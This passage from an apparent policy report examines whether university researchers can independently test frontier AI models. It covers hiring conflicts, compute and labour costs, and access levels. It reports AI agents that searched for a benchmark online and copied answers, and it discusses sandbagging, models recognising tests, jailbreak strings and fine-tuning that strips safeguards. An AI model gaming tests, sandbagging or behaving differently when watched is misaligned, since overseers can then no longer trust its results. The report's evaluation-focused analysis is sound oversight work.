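A tester who joins one developer also becomes less independent of the others. Frontier companies compete for customers and staff, but Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes them as also investing in one another, buying one another's services and relying on the same cloud providers. An employee who tests another company's model may therefore be evaluating their employer's rival, supplier and investment at once. When a developer hires a skilled tester, the public may lose an independent tester for most frontier systems.

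### The Virtue AI hires

Meta's hiring of Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo in June 2026 looks like a straightforward example. Both had worked on *DecodingTrust* (2023), a large academic study that tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for bias, privacy leaks and other faults. It found that GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but was easier to mislead with prompts designed to defeat its safeguards.

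The two had also founded a company, Virtue AI, with Dawn Song of Berkeley, another author of that study. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that all three were joining Meta's superintelligence division with other members of their team. Virtue AI sold security tools to businesses, including automated red teaming, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. According to an internal memo, Meta was hiring them to keep its products safe while it shipped them to billions of people. Li and Song would report to Nat Friedman, an executive in the division, and Koyejo to the head of Meta's fundamental research laboratory.

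The arrangement lasted just over three months. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta said on 2 October it was letting go of the employees it had hired from the start-up. Its spokesman blamed clashing work styles and said that the division remained focused on safety. A Korean report, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속"* (전, 2026), names the three founders among the people hired in June but doesn't say whom Meta dismissed. Li and Koyejo's current positions therefore need checking before either is listed as a Meta researcher or as back at a university full time.

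The founders were not fully independent even before June. Gold reports that Virtue AI, which they owned while they were professors, had worked with the US government's standards institute and with Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the developers whose models they might test. The value of that work isn't public. If it was substantial, the founders would not have met the condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter that an evaluator do no other significant business with the developer.

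The timing of Song's move to Meta raises a further problem. Her Berkeley group built Agents' Last Exam, which tests whether AI agents can do economically valuable work, and ran it on systems including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. 机器之心's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, a Chinese report on her appointment as a Meta vice-president, mentions that the outlet had covered the test only two weeks earlier. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected the results. But Meta competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, and anyone relying on the scores would want to know when her talks with Meta began. According to 雷峰网's *为什么是 Virtue AI？*, at least one other company was also interested in acquiring the start-up.

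### Influence over researchers who stay

A developer can gain influence over academics who stay at their universities by giving them shares, free credits or research grants. Even if none of a grant goes to the professor personally, it can pay for several students who would be hard to support without it.

Akcigit and colleagues found that 11.5% of academic AI researchers had a second job outside higher education between 2017 and 2021, and that these jobs supplied 7.6% of the whole group's income. The jobs were therefore probably a substantial source of income for the people who held them, making up at least 15% of their pay on average. For the share to be lower, those researchers would have to earn about eight times as much as their colleagues, which is implausible.

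Many academics with second jobs therefore probably get more than 10 or 15% of their pay from one outside employer, the threshold that Brundage and colleagues describe for auditors who depend on one client. This matters only if the outside employer has an interest in the test results. A university could find out by asking staff to name their outside employers and state what share of their pay each one provides.

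The hope of a later job is harder to detect because there is no payment to disclose. A doctoral student who finds a serious fault in a company's model may want to work there, or at a competitor that hires from the same small pool of researchers. She might give her paper a gentler title, or drop the project for one that will annoy nobody, leaving no record of the study she didn't do. Careful testing may also impress the company enough to hire her, so ambition doesn't always lead researchers to stay silent. The risk is greatest for researchers who criticise a company's plans or leaders, because such criticism is less likely than technical skill to get them hired.

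### The case for working inside

Safety researchers have good reasons to join AI developers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* observes that companies and better-resourced non-profits increasingly do the work of making models safe, and can move faster than universities. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* says that many kinds of safety research benefit greatly from privileged access to frontier models. In one kind, researchers build a model with a known flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, to test whether safety techniques can detect or remove it.

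People inside a company can also examine a system before anyone outside knows it exists. The policy writer Dean Ball joined OpenAI to work on questions six to twelve months ahead. Part of his reasoning, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, is that companies will increasingly make the most important decisions, including how to use new models internally, before any public release, when rules that apply only on release don't cover them.

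Insiders sometimes see danger early. In *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (November 2026), Parekh relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most capable internal models could be released safely. According to the report, they were debating whether to keep future models for internal use and even whether to train new ones.

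An employee who finds a fault can help fix it, whereas an outsider can usually only report it. If everyone who cared about safety refused to work for the developers, they would go on building models anyway. These are strong reasons to have good safety researchers inside the companies, but researchers who work there aren't independent. The public learned about the employees' doubts through journalists' sources, which is an unreliable way to find out that a system is dangerous.

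Whether insiders can raise a company's standards depends on what happens when they disagree with its leaders. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to stop Google from signing an AI agreement with the Pentagon. He lobbied senior colleagues and wrote to the chief executive, but Google signed anyway, and he left. This is one side's account, and the dispute was about a contract rather than a safety test. Other employees may also have won arguments that never became public. Still, Turner's account shows that a well-informed employee can object at length and have no power to stop a decision.

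### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

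The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public accounts don't settle who is right. A developer has legitimate secrets, including security details that could help an attacker, and an employee who shares them carelessly may deserve to lose their job even if the recipient is a trusted evaluator. But a company can also use a broad confidentiality rule as a pretext for punishing an unwelcome disclosure. To judge, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the policy said, and whether OpenAI had treated similar cases the same way.

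Even by OpenAI's account, the company wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and decided the penalty. Employers normally have these powers, which is why employees can't stand in for independent evaluators. The case doesn't undermine the argument that insiders see more and can fix more, but it does weaken the argument that they can be relied on to report bad news outside the company.

Outside evaluators working inside a company learn a great deal from conversations with staff, who know which logs to ask for and which results looked odd. If staff believe they could lose their jobs over a badly judged conversation with METR, they will say less, and even generous formal access will be less useful. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell an approved evaluator and letting somebody outside the company hear disputes about those rules.

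### The argument for staying outside

Chandar and Frazier draw the opposite conclusion from the advantages of working inside AI companies. They accept that the companies are ahead, noting that the median OpenAI researcher has AI agents doing the equivalent of 3.1 days' work for every day of human labour. But they see this lead as a reason to worry about the "Silicon Tower", their name for the small group of people and organisations in which expertise about AI, and the power that comes with it, is becoming concentrated. They argue that as professors and students leave for the companies, society risks losing the expertise to govern what those companies build.

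The two positions partly answer different questions. A researcher who wants to do the most good may be right to choose a company, because her work there could prevent a real accident, while her absence from a large university might hardly be noticed. But if all her colleagues reason the same way, a government that receives a developer's safety report will have nobody to read it except people who work for a developer or hope to. No company has much reason to stop hiring before that happens.

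Chandar and Frazier's case is strongest for skills that an outsider can use without seeing an unreleased model. An economist can check a company's claims about jobs against public employment data, and a lawyer can judge whether a proposed rule would bind the company that drafted it. A researcher who studies how a new model behaves during training gives up much more by staying at a university. Their independence is useful only if a developer or a government gives them something to examine.

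## How large the compute gap is and how much of it matters for testing

Companies have far more computing power than universities, but most measures of the gap concern building models. Testing an existing model usually takes far less compute, and the amount varies greatly from one test to another.

### Who builds the leading models

In 2025 companies working alone produced 87 (91.6%) of the 95 notable AI models in Stanford HAI's *AI Index*. Universities alone produced one, companies and universities together produced five, and other organisations produced two. The data come from the research group Epoch AI and don't cover every model, because its staff select models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or heavy citation.

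Universities produced the largest number of notable models each year until 2014, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* (2024). In 2023 they produced 15, and industry produced 51. The later fall from 15 to one is approximate because Epoch revises its lists, but revisions alone don't explain a drop that large.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) documented an earlier stage of this change. Among the quarter of its 650 notable models that used the most compute for their time, the share built by academic laboratories fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models released in 2022 with more than a billion parameters (weights), companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one.

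Besiroglu and colleagues argued that universities would therefore play a smaller part in scrutinising such models. But researchers can study a model that they could never have built. One of the paper's own examples is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 for anyone to download. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the number of papers that studied BERT and its relatives rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021.

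BERT was small enough to run on a single graphics card, though. Since then, the leading companies have kept the weights of their most capable models private, and the largest downloadable models have become too big to run on the machines in most university departments. The worry about scrutiny is stronger now than the BERT example suggests, because of the models' size and secrecy rather than because companies built them.

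### Chips on campus and in company fleets

Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip, and estimates that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The best-known figures for universities are much older. Harvard announced a purchase of 384 H100s in 2023, and in 2024 the University of Texas at Austin announced 600 and Princeton 300. In the same week as Princeton's announcement, Meta announced plans to buy 350,000, nearly 1,200 times as many as Princeton.

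Together, those three universities bought 1,284 chips, less than 0.01% of today's world total. Princeton would have needed about 3,300 chips by 2026 to keep the share it had in 2024. The comparison with Meta exaggerates the gap in research, because Meta also uses its chips to serve customers, but the gap would still be large after any plausible correction.

Few academics can use their university's whole cluster. In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions what computing resources they could use for a single experiment (*$100K or 100 Days*, 2024). The typical answer was four GPUs for days at a time, and the common range was one to eight. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and one reported waiting two or three days to use the university's machines.

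The respondents came through word of mouth, Twitter and academic chat channels, and most were PhD students, so the sample isn't representative. Their answers do illustrate how unequal universities' access to compute is. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four consumer graphics cards in a desktop computer, while a Swiss respondent expected a national programme to provide 10,000 H100s for the country's universities.

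### What company researchers now spend on AI

A newer form of the gap is the amount of AI that researchers themselves use, which chip counts don't measure. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, more than three times what an academic AI researcher at the 90th percentile earned in 2021.

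Fortune (2026) reported a median of more than $600 a day in mid-August, so the figure roughly quadrupled in about two months if OpenAI measured both the same way. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users ran up as much as $23,000 a day.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that the $2,400 is calculated at the list prices OpenAI charges outside customers. OpenAI's own cost of running the agents is presumably lower, but a university would have to pay roughly the list price. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents.

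If agents can replace colleagues to that extent, a university team that can't afford them is short of labour as well as computing power. But how much a lab spends on agents is a poor measure of how much it gains from them. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and its researchers still complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor judgement. An outside evaluator could also use agents only for the jobs they do well.

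### Why testing needs less compute than training

Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, or short chunk of text, in the training data. Running the finished model takes roughly two per parameter for every token it reads or writes. In the ratio between the two, the number of parameters cancels out:

training compute ÷ testing compute ≈ 3 × training tokens ÷ test tokens

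Stanford HAI reports that leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, a test that uses 10 million tokens needs about one six-millionth of the training compute, and a test that uses 10 billion needs about one six-thousandth. If the training compute cost $200 million, close to what Google spent on Gemini Ultra in 2023, the shorter test would cost about $33 and the longer one about $33,000, excluding any profit for the developer.

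The formula is crude. It leaves out failed experiments and later rounds of training, which further increase the compute needed to build a model. It also assumes that testing only involves running the model, but a tester may also want to retrain it or pay people to attempt the same tasks.

### A short set of questions

The cheapest tests send a fixed list of questions to a model through a paid interface. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. A full run therefore cost less than $150, which a doctoral student could afford to pay personally. At the same price, running the set five times on each of ten models would cost less than $7,500.

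The physicists' time is worth far more than the price of the run. A typical problem in the set would take a world expert about a day or less. The Decoder reports that METR has used a rate of $150 an hour for skilled AI research. At that rate, an eight-hour day on each of the 50 problems would cost $60,000, or 400 times the price of the run, not including the work of inventing the problems.

The test also needed experts after the model had answered. Several answers that the graders first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions. Without physicists, a team would have published a score that was too low, however much compute it had.

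The model got 49 of the 50 problems right, so the set can hardly measure any further improvement. Testing the next model will take harder problems and more of the physicists' time. A physics department has the expertise for this whether or not its computer scientists have left for industry, and universities do not lack the compute for tests of this kind.

### Long tasks for agents

Tests of agents cost more, because an agent may work for hours on one task. METR's best-known measure of agents is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. To estimate it, METR has skilled people attempt a set of tasks and uses their times to measure each task's difficulty. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to find the human time at which a model's success rate falls to 50%.

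In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set.

As models improve, the people they are compared with have to work for longer. METR's February progress report (2026) noted that the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. At $150 an hour, having three people try each of 30 tasks costs $108,000 if each attempt takes eight hours and $364,500 if each takes 27. Cost is probably one reason why, as METR (2026) observed in July, most benchmarks of AI research ability report no human baseline, or only a score at eight or 40 hours.

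The models also have to attempt each task many times, because any single attempt may pass or fail by luck. For a model that succeeds at a task half the time, the margin of error on its success rate is about 31 percentage points either way after 10 attempts, and still about 10 points after 100.

High reliability takes even more work to establish. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a tester would need to see about 300 consecutive successes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does not report a time horizon at 99% success, partly because doing so would require many more tasks. A hospital would care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one.

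OpenAI's usage gives a rough price for the agents' side of such a test. Dividing $2,400 by 5.7 workdays gives about $420 for eight hours of an agent's work. The true average is probably higher, because $2,400 is a median and a few very heavy users would raise the mean. If a model makes 10 attempts at each of the 30 eight-hour tasks and each attempt runs for four hours, the bill is about $63,000, less than the $108,000 for the human comparison. But the testers can reuse the human times for the next model, while they must pay for new runs every time, so by the second model they have spent more in total on compute than on the human comparison.

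This budget is hypothetical, and the price per attempt could easily be several times higher or lower. It suggests that a well-funded university group could run one such study, but that few groups have the ongoing funding to run one for every important release.

One way to reduce the cost is to choose a task that people have already worked on in public. METR did this with the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Their 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model to calculate that each further 1% of speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It stressed that this number was very uncertain.

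METR then let six models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with a spending limit of $10,000. If the limit applied to each model separately, one round on this task could have cost $60,000. The agents made only small contributions. The volunteers had done the human work for free, and compute was the main expense.

Other studies measure how much a model helps a person, so they need new participants each time. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a METR pilot study by Bravansky and Mahamud, randomly assigned people to work with one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. At $150 an hour, 20 participants would cost $24,000 in labour, which an ordinary research grant could cover.

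Checking someone else's agent test can take almost no compute. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using different statistical assumptions. He found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

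Another weakness is that METR treats human completion times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analysis handled uncertainty in those times, but that accounting for failed human attempts raised the time horizons themselves by 28 to 47%.

The doubling time itself might still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler had to ask METR for the data to test that. Neither reanalysis needed a large computer, but a lack of data held up the second.

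### Studying a trillion-parameter model

White-box study of a large open-weight model requires enough memory to hold the whole model. Stanford HAI notes that the parameter counts developers report have stayed near one trillion for three years, so a trillion is a reasonable size to plan for. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). Academic researchers usually have at most eight GPUs, and a machine with eight 80 GB GPUs holds 640 GB.

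| What the tester wants to hold | Bytes per parameter | Memory | 80 GB GPUs needed | Eight-GPU machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily compressed weights | 0.5 | 500 GB | 7 | 1 |
| Weights at one byte each | 1 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 2 |
| Weights at two bytes each | 2 | 2,000 GB | 25 | 4 |
| Everything needed to retrain all the weights | about 16 | 16,000 GB | 200 | 25 |

These are minimum figures, since the model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Compressing the weights reduces the number of machines needed by one, but it also changes the weights slightly, so a tester who finds an odd behaviour must check that the compression didn't cause it. Newer GPUs help more, as eight of Nvidia's H200s, with 141 GB each, can just hold the weights at one byte per weight.

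Retraining all the weights by the usual method would take 200 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, two-thirds of the number Princeton announced for the entire university in 2024. Testers can avoid needing most of these GPUs by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. This is often enough to test whether a little training removes a model's safeguards.

These sums are large for one professor but ordinary for a university. Khandelwal and colleagues found that an eight-GPU machine of this type cost less than $200,000 to buy in 2024, so two would have cost under $400,000. Reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. At that rate, two machines would cost roughly $22,000 a month, though a customer who wanted only one month would have paid more.

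Splitting a model across several machines requires a fast network and suitable software, as well as money. In the 2024 survey, 41% of the academics had no way to spread a job across several machines. One complained that this prevented work on models larger than seven billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the size considered here. So an academic may be unable to run the largest open models even at a university that owns enough GPUs.

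A group can develop its methods on a small model and use a large cluster only for the final experiments. It then needs a few weeks of cluster time, which public computing programmes could supply. The typical academic lacks the compute for these experiments, though the best-equipped universities have it.

### Whether researchers see compute as the main problem

In 2022 a team at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked AI researchers in the United States what held back their work. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, which contradicted the common view that compute was the main constraint.

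The team compiled addresses for 27,172 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences between 2016 and 2021, and for 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. About two-thirds of the people who gave complete responses worked in academia. If the team wrote to everyone on its lists, fewer than 2% replied.

About 90% of respondents said specialised knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% said they would spend first on hiring people, about a fifth on compute and a similar share on data. They also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute.

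In the previous two years, 76% of these researchers had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their needs had grown faster than their access. Heavy users worried most about getting enough compute in future, and the heaviest academic users worried more than any other group.

Gelles and colleagues found no meaningful difference between academics and industry researchers in the GPU-hours used by their most compute-intensive project. This comparison may understate the gap in compute, because an hour on a cheap GPU counts the same as an hour on an expensive one. According to Khandelwal and colleagues' figures, the data-centre GPU that academics most often reported does more than four times as many calculations per second as the most common desktop one. Besiroglu and colleagues found that industry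 teams at NeurIPS in 2021 reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did.

Researchers also adapt their projects to the compute they have. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". A researcher who gave up on large models years ago may truthfully say that compute doesn't limit her current work. The survey also doesn't capture audits that nobody planned because they seemed to need too much compute.

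The survey predates ChatGPT, and few respondents could have been paying for agents that run for hours. The survey's main finding still holds for tests like the 50 physics problems, where expertise costs far more than compute. People who run long agent tests have more in common with the survey's heavy users, so that group's worries are a better guide to their position than the overall results. Gelles and colleagues warn that their sample had too few heavy users to support strong conclusions.

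Talent is still scarce, however. In its November study, METR had models design new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored the evaluations and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A university with a large budget for agents would still need people who can decide what to test. Testing agents has added a compute problem to the shortage of skilled people that Gelles and colleagues found.

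Developers may cover some of the costs. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to the most advanced models in ChatGPT. That should help with small studies, but automated tests normally run through a separate interface, which OpenAI charges for by use. OpenAI can also withdraw the free access, and could withdraw any credits it offered. A grant from another funder avoids that risk and can pay for salaries as well as computing. When Gelles and colleagues asked what the government should provide, 325 respondents chose grants and 268 chose compute.

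## Which tests universities can run with the access they have

Even with enough people and compute, a university team can test only the parts of a system it can reach. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts what developers give outside evaluators into access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Access to the model ranges from none before release, through black-box and grey-box, to white-box. With grey-box access, a tester can see a little of the model's inner workings, such as the probability of each possible next word, or train the model further on their own data.

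Charnock and colleagues combine these into three levels. At Access Level 1, evaluators get black-box access before release, basic facts about the model and at least 20 working days. Level 2 adds grey-box access and more detailed information, and Level 3 adds white-box access and the company's full internal test reports. The levels are an attempt to interpret the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word.

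Universities normally lack even Level 1 access. Under this taxonomy, a team that uses a released product as a paying customer counts as having no pre-release access.

| What the tester can reach | A test this makes possible | Who has run such tests on closed frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Score what a company discloses | University teams |
| The product on sale | Set tasks and count failures | University teams |
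| Full reasoning text, or versions without safeguards | Tell refusal from inability | Mainly non-profits and government institutes |
| Weights and internal activity | Search for hidden abilities | No outside evaluator, as of January 2026 |
| Unreleased models and company records | Check a claim against the company's own evidence | Non-profits and government institutes, in part |

### Public documents

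Since 2023 a group of academics has scored AI developers on how much they tell the public. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. These include whether a company discloses the compute it used for its final training run and whether it discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers. The group asked companies to submit reports on their own practices and gathered the information itself for six companies. The work took a year.

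The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the first edition's average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and how people use their models after release.

The 18-point fall overstates how much individual companies changed. The group rewrote the indicators between the two editions and scored some companies, including xAI, for the first time. Six companies scored in both years lost a total of 93 points, but Meta and Mistral accounted for 66 of them. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points each, which the new indicators alone might explain. Some of the decline is certainly real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

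This audit changed what companies did, at least for a while. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, after the group asked them to submit reports instead of relying on what they had already published. The later fall suggests that publicity can lead a company to disclose information once but may not keep it disclosing more.

This kind of index measures disclosure, so a company could score well by describing a poor safety test in detail, and readers would have no way to check that the company ran the test as described. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat their evaluations. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a high test score might partly reflect a model having seen the answers.

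Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the group had finalised the scores. He took no further part, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. The paper discloses all of this on its first page. A university group can do little more when a colleague leaves for a company it has just scored.

### Products on sale

Universities can run large tests with only a customer's account. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a project led from Princeton, tested nine models on nine sets of tasks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both close to the frontier at the time. The team ran agents 21,730 times for about $40,000, less than $2 a run, and spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines so that it took hours instead of weeks.

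The most useful results came from reading the agents' logs. Some agents had searched the internet for the test itself and copied the answer. A tester who only counted correct answers would have recorded those runs as successes. Other agents failed in ways that would matter a great deal to a customer, such as paying for a flight with the wrong credit card. The team also found a mistake of its own in the logs. One of the agent programs had been leaking test data to the models, and the team threw out its results.

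Setting a model to reason for longer lowered its accuracy in most of the comparisons, even though buyers pay more for longer reasoning.

The repairs that Kapoor and colleagues describe fixed bugs in two widely used software packages for testing. These fixes help everyone who runs such tests, but none required a developer to alter a model. The Transparency Index had more visible influence on companies, perhaps because a company can publish a missing fact much more easily than it can retrain an agent.

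A university that tests a model through commercial access can record the date of every run, but it can't stop the provider from changing the model. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping its name. Someone who repeats the test a month later may be testing a different model and blame the first team for the difference in results.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, three of the eight people who wrote the Transparency Index, also worked on the leaderboard. Both projects needed only public access, so the overlap suggests that people who can organise an audit of this size are scarcer than the access it needs.

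### What black-box testing misses

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case against relying only on a model's inputs and outputs. Its central point is that a tester can find faults but cannot prove there are none, because nobody can try every possible input. If one prompt in a million triggers a fault, a tester sending random prompts needs about three million for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while an attacker who already knows the right prompt needs only one.

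A black-box tester also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to answer a question about growing a virus, the model may lack the information, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the reply. A regulator would need to respond differently to each. Asking the chatbot why it refused doesn't establish the cause because, as Casper and colleagues note, models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them.

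*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and that AI systems are unusually well suited to it. Testers can query the same system repeatedly without knowing its design, and the results reflect how it would behave in practice. Black-box access also carries less risk of leaking a company's secrets than deeper access does.

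The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both accept that some questions need deeper access. A hospital that wants to know how often a chatbot gives patients wrong advice needs a good sample of its answers and doctors to mark them. Access to the model's weights would add little. A government that wants to know whether somebody has planted a hidden trigger in a model needs much more than a sample. Casper and colleagues are right to call access to a model's outputs alone "insufficient" for the second kind of question, but the word is too strong for the first.

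Universities now have the access they need to answer the hospital's question. But the argument that black-box results are faithful depends on a model behaving the same way in a test as in use, which has become harder to take for granted.

### Full reasoning text and versions without safeguards

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text known as a chain of thought. Developers often withhold the full text from customers. They also make "helpful-only" models, which haven't had the usual training against harmful answers, but they don't sell them. Charnock and colleagues count access to both as black-box access, but a customer account usually includes neither, so a university needs the developer to agree to provide them.

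A hypothetical test of 100 questions about dangerous viruses shows what access to a helpful-only version adds. The public product answers five correctly and refuses most of the rest, so a customer can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are blocking it. If the helpful-only version answers 70 correctly, the safeguards are blocking an ability that anyone who gets round them will gain. If it answers eight, the model has little ability for the safeguards to block.

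A model's written reasoning sometimes shows whether it scored badly because it lacks the ability or because it is underperforming on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. Testers can't determine from either form of access what inside the model produced the behaviour.

Charnock and colleagues list METR, Apollo Research and government institutes in Britain and the United States as evaluators with this sort of access, but no universities. Even these evaluators have often had little time. Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had about a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European code sets out 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, testers can mostly reuse tests they already have, so a university group that has to build its own would gain little from a week's access.

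Developers have sold some grey-box access to ordinary customers, and universities can buy it too. OpenAI let customers train GPT-3.5 further on their own data, and Microsoft's cloud service offered the same for GPT-4o. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety training. A university can run the same test on a closed model for as long as the developer sells the service.

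### White-box access

A tester with black-box access can only try a prompt, read the answer and try another. With white-box access, the tester can calculate which change to the prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, using gradients, which measure how the output would shift with each small change. This method finds attacks faster. It also finds strings of apparent nonsense that defeat a model's safeguards and that a person would be unlikely to try.

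Testers can also look for information inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare the answers it gives to self-described liberals and conservatives, but may miss the topics on which it panders. An auditor with white-box access can also train a simple program, called a probe, to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If no probe can do it, the model probably isn't using that information.

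A probe may find nothing because it is badly designed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that white-box methods are imperfect, and a negative result from a weak one could falsely reassure people. White-box testing makes safety claims easier to support but doesn't prove them.

Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on any closed model. METR's employee-like access to Anthropic came later. Universities therefore had no less white-box access to closed models than other outsiders did for most of the period when their best researchers were leaving. Academics have developed many of the white-box methods on open-weight models, where these tests have uncovered harmful behaviour and sandbagging that ordinary prompting missed.

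### Unreleased models and company records

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for training data, code, internal test results and other records of how a company built and deployed a system. An auditor can use these to compare what the company says with what its staff found, trace a fault to the decision that caused it and design tests for what the staff didn't examine. The records can't reveal a risk that nobody at the company investigated or wrote down.

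Before METR published one assessment, OpenAI told METR that the assessment's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could not check this because it did not have those results. Charnock and colleagues place yes-or-no statements of this kind at their minimal level of information, and full reports and transcripts at the highest.

Outsiders have audited training data when it was public. Casper and colleagues report that audits by Birhane and colleagues and by Thiel found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related material that earlier checks of widely used datasets had missed. Outsiders cannot repeat this work on the training data of a closed frontier model. Charnock and colleagues found no sign that any frontier company had given even its chosen evaluators more than high-level information about training data.

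Individual academics sometimes test models before release. OpenAI, for example, has run a network of outside experts who try to provoke harmful answers. But these programmes support the company's own evaluation, and the company decides what to do with the findings. A professor in such a network may improve the model a good deal without producing any independent evidence about it.

### When a model recognises a test

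In May 2026, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* argued that black-box tests for deception were losing value because models increasingly recognise them. The system cards (safety reports that accompany a release) for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all describe the models writing that they might be in a test.

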